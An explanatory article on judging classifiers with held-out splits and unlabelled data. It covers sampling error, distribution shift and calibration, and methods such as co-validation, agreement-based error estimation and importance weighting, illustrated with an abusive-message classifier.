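# Judging a classifier and its data with held-out splits and unlabelled data

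## Labelled splits, unlabelled pools and the questions they answer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts email into spam and ordinary mail. Developers usually build a classifier by collecting examples, having people record the correct class of each one (its label), and running an algorithm that adjusts the classifier until its predictions match most of the labels.

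A good match on those examples proves little, because a classifier can memorise them. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples out of the fitting and score the classifier on these held-out data. In use, however, the classifier will receive unlabelled inputs, which may differ from the ones the developers collected. Since the late 1990s researchers have devised ways of comparing the labelled examples with a large collection of unlabelled inputs to estimate how often the classifier will be wrong in use, detect changes in the data, and find mislabelled examples.

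### The three labelled splits

Most developers divide one labelled dataset into three parts, the labelled splits. They fit the classifier's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, on the training split. They use the validation split to compare versions of the classifier and settle what fitting leaves open, such as when to stop training or how high a message must score before the classifier flags it. They then score the chosen version on the test split. The EU's AI Act makes the same division. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, training data are used to fit the parameters, validation data to tune the system, and testing data to evaluate it independently before it goes on the market. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial on evaluation design, that a subset used to decide when training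 stops is development data, whatever it is called.

A developer who picks the classifier with the best validation score needs a separate test split because the winning score is partly luck, even though the classifier never saw the validation examples in training. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) gives the example of a developer choosing among 1,000 random forests (classifiers that take a vote among many decision trees) that differ only in their random seed. Suppose all 1,000 have a true accuracy of 92% and the validation split holds 1,000 examples. If the forests made their mistakes independently, the best one would score between 94% and 95%. Forests that learn from the same data share many of their mistakes, so the winning score is inflated by less than this, but it is still inflated. A test split that played no part in the choice avoids this bias.

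If developers look at the test score, change the classifier and look again, they start to select on the test split too, so its score is no longer free of selection bias. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warned that repeatedly reusing held-out data this way easily leads to overfitting. They designed an algorithm that lets an analyst check many hypotheses, one after another, against the same held-out set, with a proven guarantee against overfitting.

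Even an untouched test split estimates accuracy only on data like the dataset it came from, because a random division makes the three splits resemble each other but does nothing to make them resemble data from elsewhere. If the dataset holds messages that British adults sent in 2024, such messages are the source population, and a test accuracy of 92% estimates the accuracy on more messages of that kind. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* advises drawing the test set from the same distribution as the training set, so that the evaluation is representative. Baygin and colleagues define the error that matters as the average loss in the population where people will use the classifier. The two approaches agree only when the developers drew their training data from that population.

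### A worked example and its sampling error

As an example, a team has built a classifier that flags abusive messages on a chat platform. The team's test split has 1,000 messages, 200 of them abusive.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not abusive | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The classifier is right on 160 + 760 = 920 of the 1,000 messages, an accuracy of 92%. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that really are abusive, is 160/200 = 80%. Its catch rate, the share of abusive messages it flags, is also 160/200 = 80%, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless messages it flags, is 40/800 = 5%.

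Another 1,000 messages from the same source would give somewhat different scores. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives the usual approximation of the 95% interval for a score p on n examples as p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For accuracy, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08/1,000), or about 1.7 points either way. The catch rate depends only on the 200 abusive messages, so its margin is wider, at about 5.5 points.

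The approximation is unreliable when n is small or the score is near 100%. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), a study of classifiers for autism, examines a reported accuracy of 95% on 60 test subjects, which fits 57 correct answers. One more or one fewer correct answer would change that score by 1.67 percentage points. The simple formula puts the upper end of the interval at 100.5%. The Wilson interval, a corrected version that stays between 0 and 100%, runs from 86.3% to 98.3%.

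Both formulas assume independent examples, and they can be too optimistic even when that assumption holds. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) found in experiments that the binomial distribution behind them understates the real error. Messages by one author are often alike, and Baygin and colleagues give a correction for this. With an average of m examples per author and a correlation ρ between examples by the same author, n examples carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If 100 people wrote ten test messages each, and the classifier's mistakes correlate at 0.3 within an author, the 1,000 messages carry about as much information as 270 independent ones, and the margin on accuracy is 3.2 points instead of 1.7.

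Small samples mislead most when a team scores a slice, a subset of the data that shares some property. A hospital might score a diagnostic classifier separately on patients over 80, and the chat team might score its classifier by topic. Scoring slices is useful because a strong overall score can hide a group on which the classifier does badly. But suppose the 1,000 test messages fall into 20 topics, each with 50 messages, of which ten are abusive. A topic where the classifier catches eight of the ten has a Wilson interval from 49% to 94%. Even if the true catch rate were exactly 80% in every topic, the team should expect about two topics to score 60% or less and about two others to score 100%. The lowest-scoring slices are then mostly unlucky ones, so a low score is a reason to label more messages on that topic before trying to fix the classifier.

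### The target population and the unlabelled pool

The target population is the messages users will send once the classifier is running. The team cannot label them all, but it can easily collect some, such as 10,000 messages from last week's traffic. These form an unlabelled pool, which is a set of inputs without labels meant to represent what the classifier will receive. A bank's current loan applications are also an unlabelled pool, because none has yet ended in repayment or default.

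Whether a pool represents the target population depends on how people gathered it. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 240,000 random tweets from a single day, 21 September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three annotators label each one. As they acknowledge, the sample represents only that day and that platform.

Hateful tweets made up 0.7% of the sample on average. The chat team's test split is 20% abusive because the team filled it largely with messages that users had reported. This was sensible because, if abuse is 1% of real traffic, a random 1,000 messages would contain about ten abusive ones, and the team would learn almost nothing about the classifier's catch rate. Tonneau and colleagues had this problem when they found only 31 hateful tweets among 20,000 Kenyan ones.

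Some scores from the enriched test split do not carry over to data where positives are rarer. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with the same catch rate and false alarm rate as the chat team's classifier, on 10,000 inputs of which 1% are positive. The classifier flags 80 of the 100 positives and 495 of the 9,900 others. Precision falls from 80% to 13.9%. Accuracy rises to 94.9%, but a rule that never flags anything would reach 99%.

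Real classifiers show a similar drop. The models that Tonneau and colleagues tested had a mean average precision of 40% on academic hate speech datasets, but 9.4% on the random tweets (average precision combines the precision at every possible catch rate into one number). Some of that drop occurs because hate is rarer among random tweets. In another of Baygin and colleagues' scenarios, average precision fell from 88.4% to 35.4% when only the share of positives changed, from 50% to 1%. Rarity doesn't explain the whole drop, though. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful made up nearly a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets, and political hate was much more common on Twitter than in the academic datasets. Detection was better for languages and countries where the targets of hate in the datasets were closer to those in the tweets (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data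 had no significant link with performance.

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the training, validation and testing data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and must take account of the setting in which people will use it. Developers may meet the first requirement with a combination of datasets, so a test split could still be unrepresentative on its own.

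### Three kinds of shift

Any difference between the source and target populations is a distribution shift. Researchers long used several terms for the same kind of shift, or the same term for different kinds. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposed a common set of definitions. The joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs x and labels y can be written as P(x)P(y|x), the distribution of inputs times the probability of each label given the input, or as P(y)P(x|y), the class frequencies times the distribution of inputs within each class. The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

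In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of rising wages, which gradually make an old income-based credit model fail. This is purely covariate shift only if an applicant with a given income is as likely to repay as before. If prices have risen along with wages, the same income buys less, and P(y|x) has probably changed too.

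In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. For example, more of a doctor's patients have flu in winter than in summer, but their symptoms are the same. The chat team faces label shift if abuse is rarer in real traffic than in its test split but abusive messages look the same in both. In the Twitter data, the make-up of the hateful class differed too, so the change was not label shift alone.

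Concept shift is a change in the right label for a given input. When a bank tightens its loan policy, some applicants who would have counted as good risks last month no longer do. On the chat platform, the moderators might rewrite their rules so that a common insult now counts as abuse. The messages may stay the same, in which case the unlabelled pool looks the same as before.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish covariate shift from label shift by the direction of cause. On their definitions, covariate shift arises where the input determines the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift arises where the label determines the input, as a disease produces symptoms. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, nobody can tell the two apart from the data alone. A team that assumes one or the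 other therefore needs a reason from outside the data, such as knowledge of how it chose its examples. Even that knowledge goes out of date in spam and fraud detection, because spammers and fraudsters keep changing their behaviour to get past the classifier.

### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers give each class a probability. The probability of the class they predict is their confidence, so a spam filter might mark an email as spam with a confidence of 0.97. Calibration is how well confidence matches results. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. The chat classifier is well calibrated if it is right on about 90% of the messages where its confidence is about 0.9.

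A classifier can be accurate but poorly calibrated. Baygin and colleagues' metrics guide compares well-calibrated, underconfident and overconfident versions of the predicted probabilities for 5,000 cases. All three give the same decisions and an accuracy of 76.9%. The average distance between predicted probability and observed frequency is 1.3 percentage points for the well-calibrated version, 10.6 for the underconfident one and 9.4 for the overconfident one.

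Confidence is useful because a classifier produces it for every message in the pool, where accuracy can't be measured. But checking calibration requires labels, so a team does this on the source population. Suppose the chat classifier flags messages whose predicted probability of abuse is above 0.5, and its probabilities are well calibrated on the test split. In traffic with 1% abuse, every flagged message still has a predicted probability above 0.5, but only 14% are abusive.

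### Four comparisons

A team with three labelled splits and an unlabelled pool can make several comparisons. Each kind of gap found this way has a worrying possible explanation and at least one harmless one.

| Comparison | What a gap suggests | Innocent cause of the same gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training split against the validation split | The classifier has memorised its training examples | Some classifiers reproduce their training labels almost perfectly by design and still do well on new inputs |
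| Accuracy on the validation split against the test split | The developers picked the version that was luckiest on the validation split | Chance: two scores on 1,000 messages each can differ by 2.4 points with no difference in true accuracy |
| Labelled inputs against pool inputs | The target population differs from the source population | A difference with no bearing on the label, such as an app update that changes how messages store line breaks |
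| Flag rate on the test split against flag rate on the pool | The catch rate or the false alarm rate has changed | The developers put extra abusive messages into the test split |

Wrong labels in a split can distort the first two rows as well. The third row needs no labels from the pool, and statisticians have formal tests for it, but a difference that a test finds may not matter to the classifier.

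The flag rate, the share of messages the classifier flags, takes the least work of these checks and is the easiest to misread. On the test split the chat classifier flags 200 of 1,000 messages, or 20%. Suppose it flags 575 of the 10,000 messages in the pool, or 5.75%. The gap is far too large to be chance. One possibility is that 1% of the pool is abusive and the classifier is working as it did on the test split, with 80 catches and 495 false alarms. Another is that 20% of the pool is abusive and the abusers have switched to coded spellings. In that case, the 8,000 harmless messages produce 400 false alarms, and the classifier catches only 175 of the 2,000 abusive messages, or under 9%. The flag rate is the same in both cases, so the team cannot tell which one it is in until somebody labels some of the pool.

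## Disagreement between classifiers on unlabelled data, 1997–2016

The chat team could not tell from a single classifier's flag rate whether the classifier was still working. A second classifier helps because whenever the two put the same message in different classes, at least one of them is wrong, and the team can count these messages without labels. Between 1997 and 2016, researchers found several ways to draw conclusions about error from these counts. The methods differ mainly in what they assume about the classifiers' mistakes.

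### Error as a distance

Dale Schuurmans published the earliest of these methods in 1997, as a way to choose between models of different complexity. *Metric-Based Methods for Adaptive Model Selection and Regularization* (Schuurmans and Southey, 2002) gives a fuller account, with curve fitting as its main example. A researcher with 30 noisy data points can fit a constant, a straight line, a parabola or a polynomial of higher degree. Each extra degree lets the curve pass closer to the points, so the training error never rises, but the curve with the lowest training error often swings wildly between the points.

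Schuurmans treated error as a distance. The distance between two curves is the square root of their mean squared difference over the inputs, and the distance from a curve to the truth is the root mean squared error of its predictions. For classifiers, the distance between two of them is the share of inputs on which they predict different classes, and the distance from a classifier to the truth is its error rate. These distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through the truth is never shorter than the direct route:

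d(f, g) ≤ d(f, truth) + d(g, truth)

The left side of the inequality, the disagreement rate, depends only on inputs, so a large unlabelled pool measures it accurately. The right side is the sum of the two classifiers' errors, which a small labelled set measures badly. Suppose the chat team has a simple classifier with a training error of 3% and a complex one with a training error of 1%, and the two disagree on 15% of the pool. If the training errors matched the true errors, the classifiers could disagree on at most 4% of messages. So at least one training error is much too low, and the worse classifier must be wrong on at least 7.5% of the pool. The inequality does not show which training error is too low. Schuurmans attributed the problem to the more complex model, which has more freedom to fit chance patterns in its training examples.

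His selection rule, TRI, takes the polynomials in order of degree and uses their training errors in place of their true errors. It picks the last polynomial that satisfies the triangle inequality with every polynomial before it.

Schuurmans tested the rule on a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 halfway along and which polynomials fit poorly. In each of 800 trials, he drew 30 noisy points and let each method choose a polynomial. He then divided the true error of the chosen polynomial by the smallest true error available, so a perfect choice scores 1. The table compares TRI with tenfold cross-validation and structural risk minimisation. Tenfold cross-validation fits the model on nine tenths of the labelled data and scores it on the remaining tenth, ten times. Structural risk minimisation adds a penalty for complexity to the training error.

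| Method | Median ratio | 95th percentile | Worst of 800 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | 1.06 | 1.42 | 2.02 |
| Tenfold cross-validation | 1.16 | 6.22 | 59 |
| Structural risk minimisation | 2.14 | 1,894 | 3.2 million |

TRI's advantage in a typical trial is small, and its main benefit is avoiding occasional very bad results. Schuurmans calculated the distances in this experiment from the exact distribution of the inputs, which is unknown in practice. Schuurmans and Southey therefore repeated the experiment with 200 unlabelled inputs and 1,000 trials. The medians were 1.08 for TRI and 1.17 for cross-validation, and the worst cases were 2.18 and 643. With only 25 unlabelled inputs, fewer than the number of labelled inputs, TRI's worst case rose to 64.6.

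There is a proof behind this robustness. If the best polynomial has true error e and training error at most e, and TRI picks either that polynomial or a later one, then the true error of its choice is at most 3e. By the triangle inequality, any later polynomial with true error above 3e lies more than 2e from the best one. Its training error is no higher than the best one's, so the two training errors add up to at most 2e. The distance between the polynomials exceeds this sum, so the later one fails the test.

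### Where TRI stops too early

The condition that TRI reaches the best polynomial often fails. In the 2002 experiments, TRI's median ratio on the smooth curve sin²(2πx) was 3.51, against 1.16 for cross-validation. Polynomials of even degree above four fit this curve reasonably well, but those of odd degree have a tail that goes the wrong way. Polynomials of neighbouring degree therefore lie far apart, the triangle test fails, and TRI picks a low even degree when a higher one would do better. With 20 training points, TRI reached the best polynomial in 73% of trials on the step function, 10% on this curve, and 4% when the target was a fifth-degree polynomial.

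Schuurmans's second rule, ADJ, measures the distance between two curves on both the labelled points and the pool. Suppose this distance is 0.1 on the labelled points and 0.3 across the pool. ADJ assumes that the higher-degree curve's distance to the truth is also three times as large across the pool, so it multiplies that curve's training error by three. It compares each curve with every lower-degree curve in this way, keeps the largest multiplier, and picks the curve with the lowest adjusted error.

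With 30 points on the smooth target, ADJ had a median ratio of 1.27 and a worst case of 8.35, against 1.16 and 124 for cross-validation. On the step function, ADJ's median was 1.14 and its worst case 2.10. It was therefore slightly less accurate than TRI on the step function but avoided most of TRI's underfitting on the smooth target. ADJ has a guarantee much like TRI's, but one of its conditions held in only 14% to 26% of trials, depending on the target, so the evidence for it is mostly experimental. Because ADJ multiplies the training error, it cannot penalise a curve that passes through every training point and so has zero training error. Schuurmans and Southey had to exclude such polynomials.

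These results are about curves, and classifiers should gain less from the method. A curve can be wrong by any amount between its training points, but a classifier cannot be wrong on more than 100% of inputs, so there are no errors as large to prevent. Schuurmans, Southey and colleagues added in *Metric-Based Approaches for Semi-Supervised Regression and Classification* (2006) that the method assumes a single best-fitting function at each level of complexity. That is reasonable for curves, but many classifiers can tie for the fewest training mistakes.

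They require only that the pool come from the same distribution as the labelled data. The triangle inequality holds on any population, though, so it can also reveal a distribution shift. Suppose two classifiers have errors of 8% and 9% on a large test split and disagree on 25% of the pool. At least one of them must be wrong on 12.5% of the pool or more. If nobody used the test split to choose the classifiers, overfitting cannot explain the gap, so the pool must differ from the source population in a way that raises the error of at least one of them.

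### Two classifiers from one training set

In 2004 Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, compared a learning algorithm with itself. They split the labelled training data at random into two halves, trained a classifier on each half, and counted how often the two disagreed on unlabelled inputs. (Researchers returned to this comparison for deep neural networks in the 2020s.)

For two classes, the disagreement rate has an exact relation to error. Let e(x) be the probability that a classifier trained on a random sample gets the input x wrong. Two classifiers trained on separate samples disagree on x if the first is right and the second wrong, or the other way round, which happens with probability 2e(x)(1 − e(x)). Write d for the disagreement rate over all inputs and e for the mean error. Averaging over the inputs gives

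d/2 = e − (mean of e(x)²)

The team can measure d but not the last term. However, the mean of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of their mean, so d/2 is at most e − e². Solving for e gives a lower bound:

e ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2

If the two classifiers disagree on 18% of the pool, the square root is √0.64 = 0.8, and the mean error is at least 10%. The same algebra gives an upper bound of 90%, which is too loose to be useful.

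The true error can be far above the lower bound, depending on how the mistakes are spread over the inputs. For example, three algorithms could each have a mean error of 10%. The first has a 10% chance of getting any given input wrong, so its two classifiers disagree on 18% of inputs and the bound is 10%, equal to the true error. The second guesses at random on a fifth of the inputs and is always right on the rest, so its classifiers disagree on 10% of inputs and the bound is 5.3%. The third gets the same tenth of the inputs wrong whatever its training sample, so its classifiers never disagree and the bound is zero.

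Disagreement therefore detects mistakes that vary with the training sample, but not those that every version of the classifier makes. An algorithm that puts every input in the same class would look perfect. To guard against this, Madani and colleagues used the higher of the bound and the training error. A classifier that memorised its training examples and gave the same answer everywhere else would still pass both checks, but they found that the algorithms they tried did not tend to behave like this.

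Disagreement also measures how much the error depends on the training sample. On a single input, the variance of the error is half the disagreement rate. Half the overall disagreement rate, d/2, is an upper bound on the variance of the overall error across training sets. Researchers need this variance to judge whether one learning algorithm really beats another, and Bengio and Grandvalet had proved in 2003 that no unbiased estimate of the variance of a cross-validation score is possible from labelled data alone.

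Madani and colleagues tested the disagreement method on eight tasks, including sorting newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey and picking out news stories about company earnings. They used support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, with up to 200 training examples. When they drew those examples at random, cross-validation worked better than the disagreement method. Its leave-one-out form, which trains on all the examples but one and tests on that one, generally gave a very good estimate of the true error. The disagreement method's estimate was too low, as expected of a lower bound. Cross-validation was also modestly better for choosing between 20 versions of a classifier.

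The ranking of cross-validation and disagreement reversed under active learning, where the algorithm picks which examples people label next, usually those it is least sure about. The labelled set then fills up with hard cases, so cross-validation on that set greatly overestimates the error. Disagreement on the unlabelled pool gave a closer estimate in every dataset. It also chose between classifiers better than twofold cross-validation in 16 of 26 experiments, worse in five and equally well in five. Compared with leave-one-out cross-validation, it did better in 18, worse in six and equally well in two.

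Active learning produces covariate shift by design, because the algorithm chooses examples by their inputs. The disagreement method can handle this shift because it uses the unlabelled pool, but its estimate may get worse late in the process, when further examples hardly change the classifier and disagreement approaches zero.

### Accuracy from known class frequencies

Co-validation gives a lower bound on the error. In *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010) estimated the error itself, even for a single classifier, by assuming that the class frequencies in the pool are known. This assumption is sometimes realistic. For example, health authorities often know how common a disease is, and letter frequencies in English are easy to count.

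In the simplest version, the classifier has the same accuracy a on both classes. If a share p of the messages is abusive, the classifier flags a share q made up of the abusive messages it gets right and the harmless ones it gets wrong:

q = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a), so a = (1 − p − q)/(1 − 2p)

The chat classifier flagged 5.75% of the pool. If the team knows that 1% of the traffic is abusive, the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 0.9325/0.98, or 95.2%. If the classifier is working as it did on the test split, its true accuracy on this pool is 94.9%. The estimate is close only because almost all the messages are harmless. The formula assumes that the classifier also gets 95% of the abusive messages right, but it catches 80%.

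The formula gives a badly wrong estimate if the team has the wrong frequency. When 20% of the pool is abusive and the abusers use coded spellings, the true accuracy is 77.8%, but a team that still believed the frequency was 1% would calculate 95.2%, as before. A team that knew the right frequency would calculate 124%, which is impossible and so at least shows that the classifier is not equally accurate on both classes.

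If the classes are equally common, 1 − 2p is zero and the method fails, because a classifier with the same accuracy on both classes then flags half the messages whatever that accuracy is. When p is near 50%, small errors in q become large errors in the estimate. At p = 40%, the formula multiplies them by five. In simulations, Donmez and colleagues found that small mistakes in the assumed frequency did little harm, and that overstating the balance between the classes did more harm than understating it.

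If the accuracy differs between the classes, there are two unknowns and one equation. Donmez and colleagues proved that a second pool with a different known class frequency gives the second equation, as long as the two pools differ by label shift alone. The chat team could use one pool with 1% abuse and a flag rate of 5.75%, and another with 20% abuse and a flag rate of 20%. If c is the catch rate and f is the false alarm rate, then 0.01c + 0.99f = 0.0575 and 0.2c + 0.8f = 0.2, so c is 80% and f is 5%. If abusers write differently in the second pool, solving the equations gives the wrong rates.

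In a test on real data, Donmez and colleagues trained classifiers on 300 Amazon reviews of one type of product and used them to tell positive from negative reviews of other types, 75% of which were positive. Their estimates of the error rate were off by four to eight percentage points on average, depending on the product. The training error was off by 22 to 30 points, but it is a weak baseline, and the error on held-out reviews of the original product would have been harder to beat.

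Donmez and colleagues also estimated several classifiers' accuracies jointly, assuming that the classifiers make mistakes independently given the true class. This made the estimates converge faster in simulations but made them worse on the reviews, with errors of eight to ten points. They attributed the worse results to the independence assumption.

### Three classifiers with independent errors

Independence is a strong assumption, but with enough classifiers it removes the need to know the class frequencies. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell showed in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014) that, under this assumption, three classifiers are enough to find all three error rates exactly.

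Two classifiers that each answer yes or no agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and both are wrong together on a share e₁₂ of inputs, their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

If the errors are independent, e₁₂ is e₁ × e₂, and the equation rearranges into a product:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

One pair of classifiers gives one equation in two unknowns, but three classifiers form three pairs and so give three equations in three unknowns. Suppose that on the pool the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of messages, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The left sides are then 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48 and, likewise, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels the terms for the second and third classifiers and leaves (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. So 1 − 2e₁ is 0.8, and the first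 classifier's error rate is 10%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two, so their error rates are 20% and 30%.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would give error rates of 90%, 80% and 70%. Classifiers with these error rates would agree with each other just as often as classifiers with error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, so Platanios and colleagues assume that each classifier does better than chance.

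### Mistakes that classifiers share

Classifiers that learn from similar data tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose three classifiers are each wrong on 20% of messages, and any two are wrong together on 10%. Independent errors would coincide on only 4%. Each pair agrees on 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 80% of messages, so each left side is 0.6, and 1 − 2e is √0.6, or 0.775. The method therefore estimates all three error rates at about 11%, little more than half the true rate. If the three classifiers were identical, they would always agree, and the estimated error would be zero whatever the true rate. The method overestimates error when classifiers make the same mistakes less often than independent classifiers would.

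Platanios and colleagues proposed a way to drop the assumption that classifiers' errors are strictly independent. They treat every single and joint error rate as an unknown. With four classifiers there are 15 unknowns (four single error rates, six for pairs, four for triples and one for all four), but the agreement rates give only 11 equations, so infinitely many solutions fit. The method picks the one in which the errors are as close to independent as the agreement rates allow.

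This would not help with the three classifiers in the example. Independent errors of 11% reproduce their agreement rates perfectly, so the method would choose that answer again. The rate at which all three agree adds nothing, because it follows from the three pairwise rates. A fourth classifier can help, because four error rates must then account for six pairwise agreement rates. But if all four shared mistakes to the same degree, every pairwise rate would still be 80%, and only the rate at which all four agreed could reveal the dependence.

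The method did well on data from NELL, a system at Carnegie Mellon University that reads web pages and sorts noun phrases into categories such as fruit or river. Platanios and colleagues took 15 categories with about 20,000 labelled phrases each, and used the labels only to check the estimates. Each of four classifiers judged a phrase by one kind of evidence: its spelling, the adjectives that occur with it, the verbs that occur with it, or the words and phrases around it.

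The exact solution for three of these classifiers, which assumes independence, missed the true error rates by 2.82 percentage points on average, and some of its estimates fell outside the possible range of 0 to 50%. The looser method with all four classifiers missed by 0.49 points, or by 0.82 when it had only 50 phrases per category. It also ranked the four classifiers correctly in every category. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the looser assumption, because the looser method also used an extra classifier.

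NELL's developers put considerable effort into making its classifiers err independently, but on average two classifiers were wrong together roughly nine times as often as independence predicts. The error estimates were still fairly accurate, partly because mistakes were rare. If two classifiers are each wrong 2% of the time, independent errors would coincide on 0.04% of inputs, and nine times that is still under 0.4%. With three such classifiers, the estimated error rate would be about 1.7% instead of 2%. When the error rates are 20%, as in the earlier example, a much smaller excess of shared errors distorts the estimate more.

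The method was less accurate on a harder problem. Eight people read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel, one word at a time, while a scanner recorded their brain activity, and classifiers had to pick which of two passages matched 40 seconds of the recording. Each classifier used a different feature of the text, such as the length of the words or the emotions of the characters. The estimated error rates were off by an average of 11 percentage points with four classifiers and 4.4 points with eight. Adding classifiers gives the method more agreement rates to fit, which helps as long as the new classifiers do not all make the same mistakes as the old ones.

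Rules that connect several classes are another source of evidence. In a 2017 follow-up with the same main title, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues used the fact that some classes exclude each other. If one classifier calls a phrase a city and another calls it an animal, at least one is wrong, even though they answered different questions. The method's estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on four real datasets. Such rules can expose some mistakes shared by all the classifiers for one class, which comparing only those classifiers would miss.

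### Independence within each class

The three-classifier solution requires the classifiers' mistakes to be independent over the whole pool. This can fail just because one class is harder than the other for all three. Suppose each classifier catches 80% of abusive messages and has a false alarm rate of 5%, and their mistakes are independent within each class. On a pool with 20% abuse, each is wrong on 8% of messages. Any two are wrong together on 1%, compared with the 0.64% that full independence predicts, because mistakes are more common among the abusive messages. The solution therefore gives an error rate of 7.6% instead of 8%.

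Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, required independence only within each class. Their method estimates each classifier's accuracy on each class separately, and it works out the class frequencies too, which Donmez and colleagues had to know in advance. It codes the predictions as +1 and −1 and calculates the covariance of each pair of classifiers, a measure of how far their predictions rise and fall together. If π is a classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) and b is the difference between the two class frequencies, the covariance of classifiers 1 and 2 is

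(1 − b²)(2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1)

This has the same product form as the equation for agreement rates, so three classifiers again give three equations. These leave b unknown, but a similar quantity for three classifiers at once equals −2b(1 − b²) times the three factors of the form 2π − 1. It depends on b in a different way, so comparing the two quantities gives b. The share of inputs that each classifier labels positive then gives its accuracy on each class separately. Unlike the calculation from known frequencies, the method works when the classes are equally common, but it requires more than half of the classifiers to be better than chance.

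Jaffe and colleagues proved that the estimates approach the true values as the pool grows. Their experiments on real data instead tested whether the estimates help to combine classifiers, which they can do even when they are some way off as measures of accuracy. One experiment used 19,000 readings of either high-energy gamma rays or background. They trained ten classifiers on 200 examples each and weighted their votes by estimated accuracy. The weighted vote was significantly better than a simple majority vote, and about two percentage points better than an earlier method that estimated only a ranking.

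Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, place the independence assumption on the data instead of the classifiers. They need only one classifier, but its input must divide into three parts, or views, that are independent given the true class, and its score must be a sum of one contribution from each view. The three contributions take the place of three classifiers, and how they vary together over the pool shows how strongly each one favours the right class. The method can estimate both the classifier's error rate and the average penalty on its probabilities. It allows any distribution shift, including concept shift, provided the views are independent within each class in the target population.

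Few real inputs divide into parts that are independent within each class. The opening and the end of a chat message usually share a topic, so they are related even among messages of the same class. In Steinhardt and Liang's example, people write the digit 4 in more than one way, so the top of a 4 gives clues about the bottom. Their method requires independence only within each subtype, such as each way of writing a 4, but has more unknowns to estimate.

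To avoid this problem in their experiment, they built each image from three different images of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, so that the three views were independent given the digit. They trained a classifier on 10,000 such images, then created a covariate shift by changing the brightness of new images by an amount that depended on the distance from the centre. Using 10,000 unlabelled images, the method accurately estimated the classifier's average penalty at every size of shift they tried.

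The experiment confirms the mathematics for data that meet the three-view assumption, but it cannot show how often real data meet it. Steinhardt and Liang called this assumption the most restrictive part of their method, and left open whether the error could still be estimated when the views are partly dependent.

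## Testing whether new inputs differ from the labelled splits, 2000–2019

Between 2000 and 2019, researchers developed methods that compare the pool with the held-out data, either to detect a distribution shift or to correct the test score for one. These methods depend on assumptions about how the data have changed, rather than on assumptions about how classifiers make mistakes, as the methods in the previous section do.

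### Weighting the held-out examples

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 messages in the chat team's test split are long and 200 are short, and the classifier is right on 95% of the long ones and 80% of the short ones, which gives the overall accuracy of 92%. In the pool, half the messages are short. If the classifier does as well on each kind of message as it did on the test split, its accuracy on the pool is halfway between 95% and 80%, or 87.5%.

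In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira published a general form of this correction, which researchers call importance weighting. Each labelled example gets a weight

w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

where p(x) is the frequency of the input x in the source population and q(x) is its frequency in the target population. A long message has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a short one has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The team adds up the weights of the messages that the classifier got right and divides by the total weight. The result is (760 × 0.625 + 160 × 2.5)/1,000, which is 87.5% again.

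*Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) explains that the weighted average error over the source population equals the ordinary average error over the target population. This holds only under covariate shift and when every kind of input in the target population also occurs in the source population. If the pool contains transcripts of voice messages and the test split has none, no test examples can be given more weight to represent them.

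Shimodaira used the weights to fit models, while Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, used them to score models on held-out data. They proved that leave-one-out cross-validation with weighted errors gives an unbiased estimate of the target error of a model trained on one example fewer. The proof holds for any type of model and any measure of error, but it assumes that the weights are known exactly.

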